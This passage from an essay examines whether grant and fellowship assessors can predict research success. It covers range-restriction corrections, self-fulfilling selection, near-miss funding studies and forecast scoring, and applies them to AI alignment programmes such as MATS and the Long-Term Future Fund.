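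Melin and Danell (2006) found much smaller differences among 40 applicants for a Swedish award for future research leaders, with the winners only slightly more productive than the others. A study of the Dutch research council for social science had a similar result. Bornmann and colleagues point out that both studies compared the winners only with the best of the rejected applicants, so a large difference would have been surprising. This fits the evidence from peer review, where experts also struggled to rank work that was already decent.

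The most discouraging results come from American programmes that train people as both doctors and researchers. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, by Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, used national data on 4,659 alumni and more detailed records on 593 graduates of two medical schools. They looked at college grades, admission test scores, the length of any gap after college, and applicants' age, sex and ethnicity. For the two schools, they also had the admissions committees' overall scores. None of the applicant metrics predicted how people performed during training, how much research they did later or whether they ended up in research-focused workplaces.

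Comparing the top fifth with the bottom fifth did not change the result. This evidence is limited because even the bottom fifth had been accepted, and the study couldn't include the people the committees had rejected. Brass and colleagues also cite an AUC of 0.70 as the usual minimum for acceptable discrimination. A signal with an AUC of 0.60 would fail that standard but could still help a committee that had nothing better.

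### Correcting for the people who weren't admitted

Studying only the people who scored well can make a rating look much less predictive than it is. In a famous example, scores on the psychologist Robert Thorndike's test for trainee pilots correlated at 0.64 with completing flight school, but at only 0.18 among the top-scoring 13%. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, use this case to argue that studies of funded grants can't fairly test the NIH's panels. They analysed 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008, of which the NIH funded 17.4%, and 97% of the funded ones had scores of 30 or better. Both work for the NIH office that runs most of those panels, so they have a stake in the question, but their statistical point is sound.

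The usual correction for range restriction estimates the correlation among all applicants as ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)), where r is the correlation among those admitted and u is the spread of ratings among applicants divided by the spread among those admitted. With r = 0.2 and u = 2, the estimate is about 0.38.

The formula comes from fitting a straight line to a plot of outcomes against ratings. If the line has slope b, the ratings of admitted people have a standard deviation of s, and outcomes scatter around the line with a standard deviation of e, then the correlation among admitted people is r = bs / √(b²s² + e²). Among all applicants, the ratings have a standard deviation of u × s, while b and e stay the same. Replacing s with u × s and using r to eliminate b and e gives the formula.

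The size of u depends on how selective the programme is. The next table applies if ratings follow a bell curve and the programme admits only the people with the highest ratings.

| Share admitted | u | Corrected r if the observed r is 0.1 | Corrected r if the observed r is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 2.7 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

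These increases are large, but they depend on three assumptions. A one-point difference in rating must correspond to the same difference in outcomes at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Outcomes must vary equally at every rating, and assessors must not have used other information that also predicts the outcome.

The correction can go too far, as it does with the NIH data. Percentile scores run evenly from 0 to 100 among all applications, so they have a standard deviation of about 29. For Li and Agha's funded grants, u is about 2.8 and the corrected correlation is about 0.25. For the narrower sample of Fang and colleagues, u is about 5.2 and the correlation is about 0.41. Both correlations are supposed to describe the same applicants. The second is too high because scores matter most among the very best applications, and the formula applies that steep slope to everyone else. Fellowship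 applications could easily have the opposite problem. If a test separated hopeless applicants from adequate ones but didn't predict differences among the adequate ones, the correction would be too small.

The correction is also too small for Thorndike's pilots. Admitting the top 13% makes u about 2.3, which raises the correlation from 0.18 to only 0.39, far below the true 0.64. One likely reason is that trainees could only pass or fail, so if nearly everyone with a high score passed, their results varied too little for the scores to predict much.

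Assessors' use of information besides the scores usually makes the correction too small as well. About 15% of the awards that Lindner and Nakamura studied went to applications that the scores alone would have excluded. NIH staff had chosen these applications and often negotiated changes to the plans. Li and Agha found that the few funded grants with scores worse than 50 did better than their scores suggested. These exceptions flatten the relationship between scores and results among funded grants, and the formula treats them as typical of all applications with poor scores.

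The correction is too large if the employer never used the rating to choose people. Sackett and colleagues criticized earlier research on ordinary jobs for overcorrecting in this way.

The correction also magnifies chance error. If a fellowship follows 60 people and finds a correlation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.43. After correcting with u = 2, the interval runs from −0.11 to 0.69, so the rating could be anything from useless to highly predictive.

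### How selection makes its own predictions come true

Assessors could avoid the correction by following all applicants, including those they rejected. But accepted applicants get money, colleagues and prestige that rejected ones don't, and these advantages can produce the success that the rating seemed to predict.

Suppose that 200 equally able people apply for 100 fellowships, the funder chooses at random, and a fellowship raises a person's chance of a successful research career from 20% to 40%. Then 40 of the fellows and 20 of the rejected applicants would succeed. The funder's choices would predict success with an AUC of 0.62, although they contained no information about anyone's ability.

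Economics doctorates show how hard it is to remove this effect from real data. Bai and colleagues found that referees' opinions at the time of application predicted who would get a post at a top-ten economics department. The table shows where those people earned their doctorates.

| Rank of doctoral programme | Students | Later at a top-ten department | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 285 | 27 | 9.5% |
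| 6 to 10 | 288 | 16 | 5.6% |
| 11 to 20 | 371 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Other economics programmes | 661 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Other doctorates | 851 | 4 | 0.5% |

Better training, more famous referees and a more impressive name on the CV presumably account for some of the tenfold drop in success between the tenth programme and the eleventh, since talent probably doesn't fall that sharply. The lower rows contain few successes, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

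An applicant whose score from referees was one standard deviation higher had about 1.9 times the odds of getting a top-ten post, or about 1.4 times after Bai and colleagues adjusted for the rank of the applicant's programme. The adjustment was right if the programmes made their students' careers, but if they only sorted people by talent, it removed real information about the applicants and 1.9 is closer to the truth. The data can't show which is the case, and even the 1.4 partly reflects what hiring committees happen to like.

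Li and Agha avoided the worst of this problem by comparing only funded grants, but that brought back range restriction. The comparison also wasn't perfectly fair, because the NIH cut budgets and shortened projects more for funded applications with worse scores, and those applicants waited longer for their money. Some of the extra citations for grants with good scores may therefore come from receiving more of the funding they requested.

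### Near-winners and near-losers

Researchers can measure the effect of winning by comparing people who narrowly won with people who narrowly lost. Chance decides most of these cases, so the two groups should be about equally good when they apply.

Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018) compared applicants who scored just above and just below the funding line for early-career grants from the main Dutch research funder. Reviewers had given the two groups almost the same scores, but over the next eight years the funded group collected more than twice as much research money. This was partly because the rejected applicants applied for fewer grants afterwards.

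Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang (2019) compared junior scientists who had narrowly won or narrowly missed an NIH grant. A near miss was associated with a more than 10% chance that the scientist would disappear permanently from the NIH's system. Yet those who carried on did better than the narrow winners. Over the next five years, about 16% of their papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field, compared with about 13% of the winners' papers.

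These findings can both be true, because one concerns money for everyone who applied and the other concerns citations for those who stayed. An invented example has 100 near-winners and 100 near-losers, with half of each group strong and half weak. Each person who stays writes ten papers, and 20% of the strong people's papers are hits, compared with 10% of the weak people's. The winners all stay, and 150 of their 1,000 papers (15%) are hits. Among the losers, 20 of the weak people give up, and the remaining 80 people write 800 papers, of which 130 (about 16%) are hits. The losers who stayed have a higher hit rate than the winners, although nobody has improved and the losers as a group have produced less than the winners.

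Dropout doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. When the three researchers removed enough weak performers from the winners to match the near-losers' higher dropout, the near-losers still did better. The setback may have made some of them work harder or choose better questions. It's also possible that people who keep going after a rejection are more determined, which removing weak performers couldn't fully account for. In either case, the advantage applies only to those who stayed, so it would be a poor argument for rejecting more people.

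The American economic stimulus of 2009 temporarily let the heart institute fund applications that it would normally have turned down. *Citation Impact of NHLBI R01 Grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) compared 165 of these grants with 458 that had met the usual standard. The extra grants were shorter and smaller, but their citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable from that of the others. Wang cautions that this doesn't prove the two groups were equal, but it does suggest that applicants just below the line mainly lacked money, and that a funder with a larger budget could go somewhat further down its list without much loss.

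### What carries over to alignment

Almost every outcome in these studies is a publication count, a citation count or a later employer's decision, and none of them measures research taste. Lindner and Nakamura argue that scientists often cite papers to persuade readers, and cite strong positive results much more than equally relevant weak ones. Citations may be an especially misleading measure of good judgement. A researcher who shows that a popular safety method can't work might save the field years of effort but receive few citations, because people would stop writing about the method.

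Reviewers may also share their field's enthusiasms with the people who later cite the work. In biomedicine, patents provide a partial check on this, since private firms hold most of the patents that build on NIH-funded papers. Li and Agha found that grants scored one standard deviation worse were followed by 14% fewer patents. Alignment has no similar group of outsiders whose use of the research would show that it worked.

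The size of the NIH correlations is also a poor guide to what to expect in alignment. NIH panels mostly judge detailed plans from working scientists, and for most of the period the applications ran to 25 pages. Alignment fellowship applications are often short and come from people with no research record, so each rating probably contains more error. But beginners also differ from one another more than NIH grant holders do, so assessors have larger differences to detect. An AUC of 0.52 or 0.54 is a reasonable basis for caution about ratings used to fill the last few places on a shortlist, but it is little evidence about how well ratings work in the first round of rejections.

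Self-fulfilling selection is probably a bigger problem in alignment than in biomedicine. A scientist rejected by the NIH usually still has a laboratory and a salary, while someone rejected by an alignment fellowship may have neither a mentor nor an income. The field also has few funders, and they often hear about candidates from the same people. Of MATS's earlier alumni, 75% now work in the field, but this may be due in good part to the mentoring and contacts that MATS gave them. MATS might have had a similar result if it had chosen at random among decent applicants.

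Assessors can allow for this when they meet someone whom others have rejected. If two people applied to a fellowship two years ago and one narrowly missed out, the fellow should by now have the better CV even if both were equally promising, because the fellowship also helps. It is fairer to ask what each person achieved with the help they had, though an assessor can only estimate how much that help was worth.

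There is also some evidence that early results help predict later achievement more than refining the initial rating does. Church and colleagues studied 3,710 papers on computational linguistics from 2016. A paper's citations in 2017 correlated at 0.75 with its citations in 2021. Acceptance by the field's main conference correlated at no more than 0.14 with citations in any of the first four years. The comparison exaggerates the advantage of early citations, because a yes-or-no measure that is "yes" for only a few papers can't correlate strongly with a count that varies enormously, and because a paper that people already cite is easier to find and cite again. Still, an assessor with ten more hours to spend on a candidate would probably learn more from reading the first results of a short trial than from rereading the application.

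## Checking assessors' records in alignment

Assessors can find out whether they are good at spotting researchers only by checking how their past decisions turned out. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, did this for 23 grants the fund made in November 2018 and April 2019. Sempere, an outsider to the fund, quickly searched for each grantee on Google and two forums, then judged whether the grant had achieved its stated purpose or something as valuable.

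| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

The six grants in the last row took over a third of the money. If they all failed, 48% of the grants met expectations, and if they all succeeded, 74% did. Sempere first took silence as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grants he found work that was unpublished or just hard to find. (He describes the result as a success rate of 30 to 40%, which doesn't obviously match his own table.)

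The reviewer left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest. He didn't look at anyone the fund had rejected, so the review can't show whether the managers chose better people than they turned down. It is also only partly about research taste, as his two published examples are a YouTube channel on AI alignment and a community centre in Moscow.

People disagreed about whether the results were good. Sempere was a little disappointed, but thought the fund might be taking about the right amount of risk. One reader thought it had succeeded too often for a fund meant to produce rare, great successes. Another saw roughly equal numbers of good surprises, bad surprises and expected results, and took this as a sign that the managers had judged their grants accurately. That last claim, at least, would have been easy to check if the managers had written down how likely they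 thought each grant was to succeed.

Sempere observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do much better than the others. That is plausible, but people with established records also leave more traces online, so his method would tend to make them look more successful.

### Later checks on funders

In 2023 Giving What We Can, which advises donors, evaluated the Emerging Challenges Fund, run by the philanthropic adviser Longview. The evaluators read the fund's public communications and some private material, including the reasoning behind a selection of grants, and compared the fund with the Long-Term Future Fund. They hadn't made the grants themselves, which is an advantage. But good reasoning is weaker evidence than good results, since a manager can argue carefully for a project that fails.

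A forum user looked through EA Funds' public database and questioned several grants, including $100,000 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. This kind of review can expose a bad decision, but it is weak evidence about a fund's overall judgement because the reviewer picked the cases that looked surprising.

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers did some checking themselves. When readers asked about follow-up, one manager said they were short of time and would mostly look at past results when a grantee reapplied. This gives the manager a practical reason to review the results well, but it misses grantees who don't reapply because they found a job or gave up. The person judging the results may also be the one who recommended the first grant.

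### What MATS mentors expected in 2024

MATS has something closer to a set of forecasts. Halfway through its winter 2023–24 programme, it asked mentors what each fellow (then called a scholar) was likely to be able to achieve within a year if they wanted to. MATS reports that, of the 56 fellows evaluated, mentors thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI lab's safety team, and 16% could found a new safety organisation.

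These forecasts are hard to score. If a scholar didn't publish, the mentor can say the scholar could have but chose to do something else. "Likely" could also mean 55% or 95%. And the mentors had a stake in the answers, because MATS had selected the scholars to the mentors' specifications.

Three later sources cover some of the same people.

| Source | Scholars covered | Scholars missing | Who reported the results |
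|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up, late 2024 | 18 | 18 others who took an extension and 27 who didn't | The scholars, with MATS staff summarising |
| Alumni survey, 2025 | 10 | 53 | The alumni who chose to answer |
| Publication tracker, 2026 | 51 | About 12, some probably listed under later cohorts | MATS, by counting papers |

None of the three mentions the forecasts, covers rejected applicants or uses a judge from outside MATS.

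In the first, MATS surveyed and interviewed scholars about five months after the extension, or ten months after the mentors' forecasts. By then, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and 17% (three of the 18) were unemployed. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and succeeded. This seems to count against the 41% forecast, although scholars who had received an offer straight after the main programme would have had less reason to take the extension.

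The figures on papers are less clear. The summary says 75% of scholars published their results in some form and 57% of those had a paper accepted by a conference, which would be 43% of all scholars. The main text says 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. Neither figure is limited to first authors or top conferences.

The tracker covers more people over a longer period. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 33 of the 51 scholars listed under that winter's programme or its extension (65%) had at least one publication of any kind. The mentors had expected more people to achieve something harder in less time, so they probably overestimated what scholars would do, though they may have been right about what scholars were able to do.

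The same cohort looks much better in the survey. All ten respondents from it told MATS they had published since the programme, and seven reported a paper at a top conference. If the ten had been a random sample of the people in the tracker, the chance that all of them had published would be less than 1%. Alumni may count more things as publications than the tracker includes, but the more likely explanation is that successful alumni are more willing to answer surveys, as MATS warns.

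The survey's job figures are harder to trust. Its table implies that, across all cohorts, 81% of respondents work at a frontier lab and 95% at an AI safety organisation. The commentary puts the share at AI safety organisations at 50 to 80% or more, so MATS may have misclassified employers.

Respondents also said that MATS had improved their skills (32 mentions), strengthened their CVs (30), given them professional connections (24) and led to a mentor's reference (21). Many alumni therefore believe that being chosen helped their careers, apart from anything they learned.

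### Writing down a probability

An assessor who chooses the measure when making the decision can avoid most of these problems. "She will do well" is too vague. A better forecast is "By October 2029, at least two of three independent researchers will say that she chose a problem worth a year of work." The assessor should write down one probability that this happens if the candidate gets the place and another if they don't, because the place itself may help the candidate. Only the probability that matches the actual decision can be scored.

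The usual score is the Brier score, which is the average of (probability − result)², where the result is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a funder accepts A and B and rejects C and D:

| Candidate | Probability | Good outcome? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| B | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| C | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| D | 10% | No | 0.01 |

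The errors add up to 0.90, so the Brier score is 0.225. Someone who said 50% every time would get 0.25, so the funder did only slightly better. A more confident funder who gave the same candidates 95%, 90%, 10% and 5% would score 0.41, although both funders ranked them in the same order.

The score rewards honest forecasts. If a funder believes the chance of success is q but writes down p, its expected error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q. So a funder can back long shots without being penalised, as long as it admits they are long shots. A funder that gives each of ten grants a 20% chance of success and sees two succeed has forecast well.

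A funder should check whether its score beats the one it would have got by giving every candidate the average success rate. If only 10% of candidates succeed, a funder who says 10% for everyone will score 0.09, which looks excellent but shows no ability to tell candidates apart.

### Rejected candidates, blind judges and a lottery

In the example, the funder's largest error was about C, whom it rejected. If it followed only A and B, its score would be 0.20 and it would never learn about C. The application form could include an agreement to answer one short questionnaire three years later. Rejected people can be traced for much longer. Economists have followed 3,075 doctors who applied to a US government research training programme between 1965 and 1975, including those it turned down. If someone can't be found, the funder should record the result as unknown, because Sempere's search showed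 how easily silence can be mistaken for failure.

The people who judge the outcomes shouldn't know how the assessor rated anyone or who got a place. The funder could give them two pieces of work by each person, with names and acknowledgements removed. The field is small, so the judges will recognise some of the authors. They should say when they do, so that the funder can check whether leaving out those cases changes the result. Each person's work needs several judges, because a single reading of research is so unreliable.

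Finally, the funder can choose at random among candidates near the cutoff. Suppose it has 20 places and 12 people are clearly good enough. It can't confidently separate the next 24, so it draws lots among them for the last eight places. Because the draw is random, any later difference between the eight winners and the 16 losers that is larger than luck would produce comes from getting a place, not from ability.

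The lottery also allows a fairer test of the ratings. The twelve top-rated people and the eight lottery winners all got places, so if the funder treats both groups alike, its help can't explain why the twelve do better, if they do. Treating them alike means not telling mentors who got in by lottery. The test still won't show how well the funder judges people rated far below the cutoff.

### Why small programmes learn slowly

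Even a well-designed test needs a lot of people. To find out how many, the funder first has to convert the correlation it hopes to detect, r, into z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)). With n people, the sampling error of z is about 1/√(n − 3). By the usual standard, a result is significant if it is at least 1.96 sampling errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time (known as 80% power), the true value has to be another 0.84 errors out, which makes 2.80 in total. Therefore:

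people needed = (2.80 / z)² + 3

| True correlation | People needed | Years for a programme that follows 20 people a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 | 39 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 47 | 2 |

The programme then has to wait for the last group's results, and looking at the data early doesn't avoid the wait. With 20 people, a correlation must be at least 0.44 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.2, a programme that announces a significant result after one year will be overestimating its judgement, because the correlation it reports will be more than twice the true one.

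The lottery is slow too. Suppose 50% of winners and 30% of losers go on to do good research. To detect that difference with 80% power, the funder would need about 69 winners and 138 losers, which would take nine rounds like the one above.

Following rejected candidates saves more time than it takes. If a programme admits the top fifth of applicants, range restriction can reduce a correlation of about 0.2 among all applicants to about 0.1 among those admitted. Testing the ratings would then take 783 admitted people, compared with 194 people drawn from the whole pool.

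Adding judges also helps, and judges are usually easier to find than another hundred candidates. Suppose one judge's verdict on a candidate's work has a reliability of 0.3. Averaging four judges' verdicts raises this to 0.63, which raises the observed correlation by 45% and roughly halves the number of candidates needed.

Programmes could also pool their records if they agreed to use the same form and track the same outcome. Lightcone Commons would be a good place to start. According to EA Funds, Lightcone Commons has received almost all of the Long-Term Future Fund applications that applicants allowed to be shared, so its evaluators may rate some people whom the fund's old managers had already assessed.

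MATS already has data it could use to check its mentors' judgment. In winter 2023–24, mentors rated their scholars' taste, giving an average of 7.2 out of 10. Later evaluation forms left taste out. MATS could ask outside researchers to judge what those scholars have chosen to work on since, then compare these judgments with the mentors' ratings. With 56 scholars, the comparison could detect a correlation of about 0.37 or higher, so a positive result would be interesting, but finding no correlation wouldn't rule out a weaker one.

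### Which outcomes could stand for taste

The choice of outcome matters more than how the score is calculated, because a funder that measures popularity will learn to predict popularity. A funder could check whether other people later used the work. If researchers keep building on someone's experiments, that person probably chose something useful. But a method can also spread because a large company released it with good documentation, or because funders wanted more work on that topic. Even impressive numbers can leave the important outcome unknown. Sempere found that the YouTube channel's average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000 per video, but he still didn't know whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors.

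Adoption is better evidence when the user has to give something up. If a developer delays releasing a model because a lie-detecting probe raised an alarm, the developer evidently trusts the probe. A citation in an introduction is weaker evidence because it requires no sacrifice. The funder should also compare each project with others on the same topic from the same year, so that a popular topic doesn't raise the score of everyone who works on it. However, this comparison gives no credit to people who saw early that the topic was worth choosing.

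Another option is to score the candidate's forecasts against those of colleagues. But if the questions are about what the field will do, this can also reward knowing what is fashionable. A person could correctly predict that the number of papers on probes will double next year while believing that most of them will be worthless. Questions about experimental results avoid this problem, though people tend to write them about popular topics.

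The most direct measure is to ask other researchers, some years later, whether the person assessed chose well. In 2024, MATS defined taste to include which questions to investigate, which assumptions to test and when to abandon a line of research. Judges could score each of these separately. To avoid mistaking luck for judgement, they should say both whether the choice made sense given what people knew at the time and whether it worked.

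Fashion also influences later judges. If the field has turned against interpretability by 2031, they may mark down a sensible interpretability project from 2026. The funder can include judges from rival schools of thought and ask each to name the evidence that changed their view of the problem. If a judge can only say that nobody works on the problem any more, the low mark probably reflects fashion.

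A funder could use all three measures, but it should choose them and their weights before it sees any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to rely on whichever measure makes its funding decisions look best.

### Cost, privacy and delay

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund had a fair point that a careful review takes hours they could spend on new applications. But the judging is fairly cheap. If three judges each spent half an hour on each of 194 people, they would need 291 hours. At $119 an hour, the rate for the experts in TasteVal, that would cost about $35,000, slightly more than one of the three-month trials in the earlier example. Finding the people and preparing their work would add to the cost. A fund could also pay outsiders to do the review. When Sempere's review appeared, the head of EA Funds suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that forum readers rated highly, whatever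 it concluded, but worried that this might encourage people to write what the fund wanted to hear.

Privacy is a more serious objection. Sempere showed his grant-by-grant verdicts to some of the fund's managers but didn't publish them, because a bad review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and his verdict might be wrong. Some grantees also ask for privacy themselves. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, and Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million, asked it to leave them out of its public reports. Outsiders who rely on those reports will miss these grantees.

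A funder can test its assessors without naming any candidates. It could publish only each assessor's score and the totals, and let an outside group hold the files. This protects candidates better in large programmes than in small ones. If a mentor has eight fellows and reports that one chose a poor problem, the other seven can probably guess who it was. Small programmes should publish results only after combining several years of records or pooling them with other programmes.

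Assessors may have left by the time results arrive. The Emerging Challenges Fund is closing, like the Long-Term Future Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Giving What We Can notes in *Transformative AI Fund* that it has not yet evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund's successor. Each assessor should therefore keep a personal record and take it to their next job.

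Old applications offer a quicker test. A fund could take 200 applications from 2021, remove the names, and ask its current assessors to rate them. Comparing the ratings with what the applicants have done since could give an answer within a few weeks. The test would overstate the assessors' skill, because they would still recognise some applicants and would know which topics became popular after 2021. An assessor who did badly even with those advantages would have good reason to doubt their ratings of this year's candidates.
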